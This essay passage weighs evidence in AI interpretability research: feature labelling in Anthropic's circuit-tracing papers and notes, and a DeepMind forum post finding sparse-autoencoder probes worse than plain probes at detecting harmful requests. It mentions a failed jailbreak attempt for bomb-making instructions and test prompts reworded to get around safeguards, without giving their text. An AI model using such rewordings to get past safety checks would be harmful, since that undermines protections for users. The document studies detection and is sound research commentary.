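Even a complete list of features can mislead if the example texts are unrepresentative. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) study a failed attempt to trick Claude into explaining how to make a bomb, using a prompt that the *Biology* paper had left out. They found no features specifically about making bombs behind Claude's refusal, but the published examples made a few features in their graphs look specific to bomb-making. Those examples came from an open dataset that was too narrow. They had labelled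 the features using internal examples from different data, and further tests showed that one of the features also responded to the word "bomb" in usernames and code. A reader who checked every feature would have had good reason to object to the note's argument, and could not have seen the internal examples behind the labels.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers made similar mistakes themselves. When they labelled addition features from example texts alone, they thought one responded to answers ending in 5, but it actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. The researchers could tell the labels apart because they had plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also published an interactive view of the connections between all 2,931 features that were prominent when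 the 18-layer model added two-digit numbers.

Nobody can list every sentence about Texas or about refusing a request, and the researchers ask how much worse their labels must be for subjects like these. Readers therefore can't use a browser for ordinary language to determine whether a label is right, however many features it contains.

Researchers can sometimes make a claim easier to check by studying a smaller model. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in their 2026 paper on the thread, which used a tiny language model to study interference weights, connections that look meaningful but don't help the network. *Circuit Tracing* had described the problem in the 18-layer model, where many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to features with no clear relation to games. Outsiders could more easily build a model similar to the tiny one, so a sceptic could challenge the results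 without access to Claude, though the results may not hold for Claude.

### What the informal notes contain

Chen and Lindsey's warning about narrow examples appeared in the April 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, which opens with the usual request that readers treat its contents like remarks at a lab meeting. Readers who do so will give the warning little weight, although the *Biology* paper also takes its published examples from open datasets.

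The same issue contains a better sample of failures than most finished papers. Chen and Batson list the ten features that are active most often in the stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They offer plausible interpretations of six and invite readers to investigate the rest. They chose the ten by a fixed rule, so they couldn't leave out features that were hard to interpret. Chen and Lindsey also admit that their graph doesn't show why Claude refused, again because it leads back to error nodes.

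The notes are less thorough than the papers, but their authors have less reason to leave out what didn't work. So it would not be quite right to trust both equally because they share the same attractive template, or to trust the notes less because of their disclaimer.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its first progress update on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site where every post has the same plain layout. The team said Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" had inspired the update. It covered replications, negative results and other work that didn't yet meet the team's standard for a paper.

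### A plain post about a negative result

In March 2025, the DeepMind team used the same informal format for one of the field's more consequential results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described their forum post as a list of snippets that weren't a good fit for a paper. The post examined whether sparse autoencoders were useful. The team had invested heavily in this method, which produced the features in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

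Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Smith and colleagues chose a task with answers they could check, deciding whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes, simple classifiers that other researchers had used on BERT, on 4,046 examples of a Gemma 2 model's internal activity. Some probes could use all the activity at one layer, and others only a few of the autoencoder's features.

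They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with tricks that were absent from the training data. Some harmful requests used new wording designed to get around the model's safeguards. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would do better on new examples, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Instead, the unrestricted probes were nearly perfect, even on new examples. Probes with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the unrestricted probes on new examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

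The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison. They point out that this was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the unrestricted probes might otherwise have relied on the same patterns and done worse on new data.

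The post has ordinary charts and no feature browser, yet a sceptic could check its main claim more directly than the claim about Dallas. Gemma is an open model, DeepMind had released its original autoencoders, and each example has a label that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature. The sceptic couldn't repeat the work exactly, because some of the new examples come from an internal dataset.

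The result is also more credible because it went against the team's interests. The researchers had good reason to hope that their earlier work was useful, but they announced that they would give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

The interpretation is more open to dispute. In the comments, Sam Marks, who had helped build one of the models that Lindsey and colleagues studied, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have won this comparison. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. One of the post's authors replied that the team had also changed direction because of other failed applications and known defects of the method. The author still thought the size of the gap was a bad sign, because it suggested that the autoencoders had missed the concepts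 that mattered.

Marks is probably right that we can learn little from the experiment about whether the features are real, but it is still good evidence that someone who wants to detect harmful requests should start with an ordinary probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Simple methods matched autoencoders at, among other things, finding accidental patterns and low-quality datasets. But two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind post, so the paper isn't fully independent support.

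People noticed the post despite its plain layout. An editor at LessWrong, the forum where it also appeared, promoted it because it reported negative results and seemed well calibrated about how much those results should change people's minds. Google DeepMind's name probably helped too.

These examples don't show that plain work is generally stronger. The DeepMind post is unusually good for a plain page, and many forum posts have neither designed figures nor much evidence. The DeepMind post also addresses a different problem from the *Biology* paper. Smith and colleagues tested whether a tool does a known job, while Lindsey and colleagues looked for mechanisms that nobody had thought to test for. To find out how design relates to the quality of evidence, someone would have to pick polished and plain papers at random and have specialists rate the evidence without seeing the layout.

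### Open laboratory or guided tour

Anthropic briefly argues for its format on the thread's home page, saying that interpretability research "benefits a lot from interactive articles" and naming *Activation Atlases* as a striking example. The papers make a stronger case. Lindsey and colleagues give readers the same interface that the team uses in its research, so readers can find things the team would have preferred they not find. Chen and Lindsey evidently expected some readers of their note to notice that the bomb features didn't seem to fit its argument, and explained why.

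*Circuit Tracing* also has interactive graphs of failures. For example, readers can open the graph for the multiple-choice question and confirm that it doesn't explain the answer. Authors who only wanted to impress readers would not have built this graph.

But an interactive page can still limit readers to what the researchers chose to show. Readers of the *Biology* paper choose where to click, but only within graphs that the researchers pruned and labeled, for prompts the researchers selected. They can't enter their own sentence to see whether Claude handles Fresno or Miami as it handles Dallas. On Neuronpedia they can do this for a few open models, and so could find a case that contradicts the researchers' account. This difference matters more than how smoothly the figures work, because a reader who can only revisit the researchers' successes will find it hard to learn how often the method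 fails.

Anthropic could let readers judge this without releasing Claude by drawing 50 prompts at random from a public dataset and publishing the graph for each, including the graphs nobody could make sense of, just as *Circuit Tracing* shows 50 random features. If a quarter of graphs are really satisfying, readers should find about 12 or 13 satisfying ones. They could then estimate the share themselves, though with so few prompts the estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.
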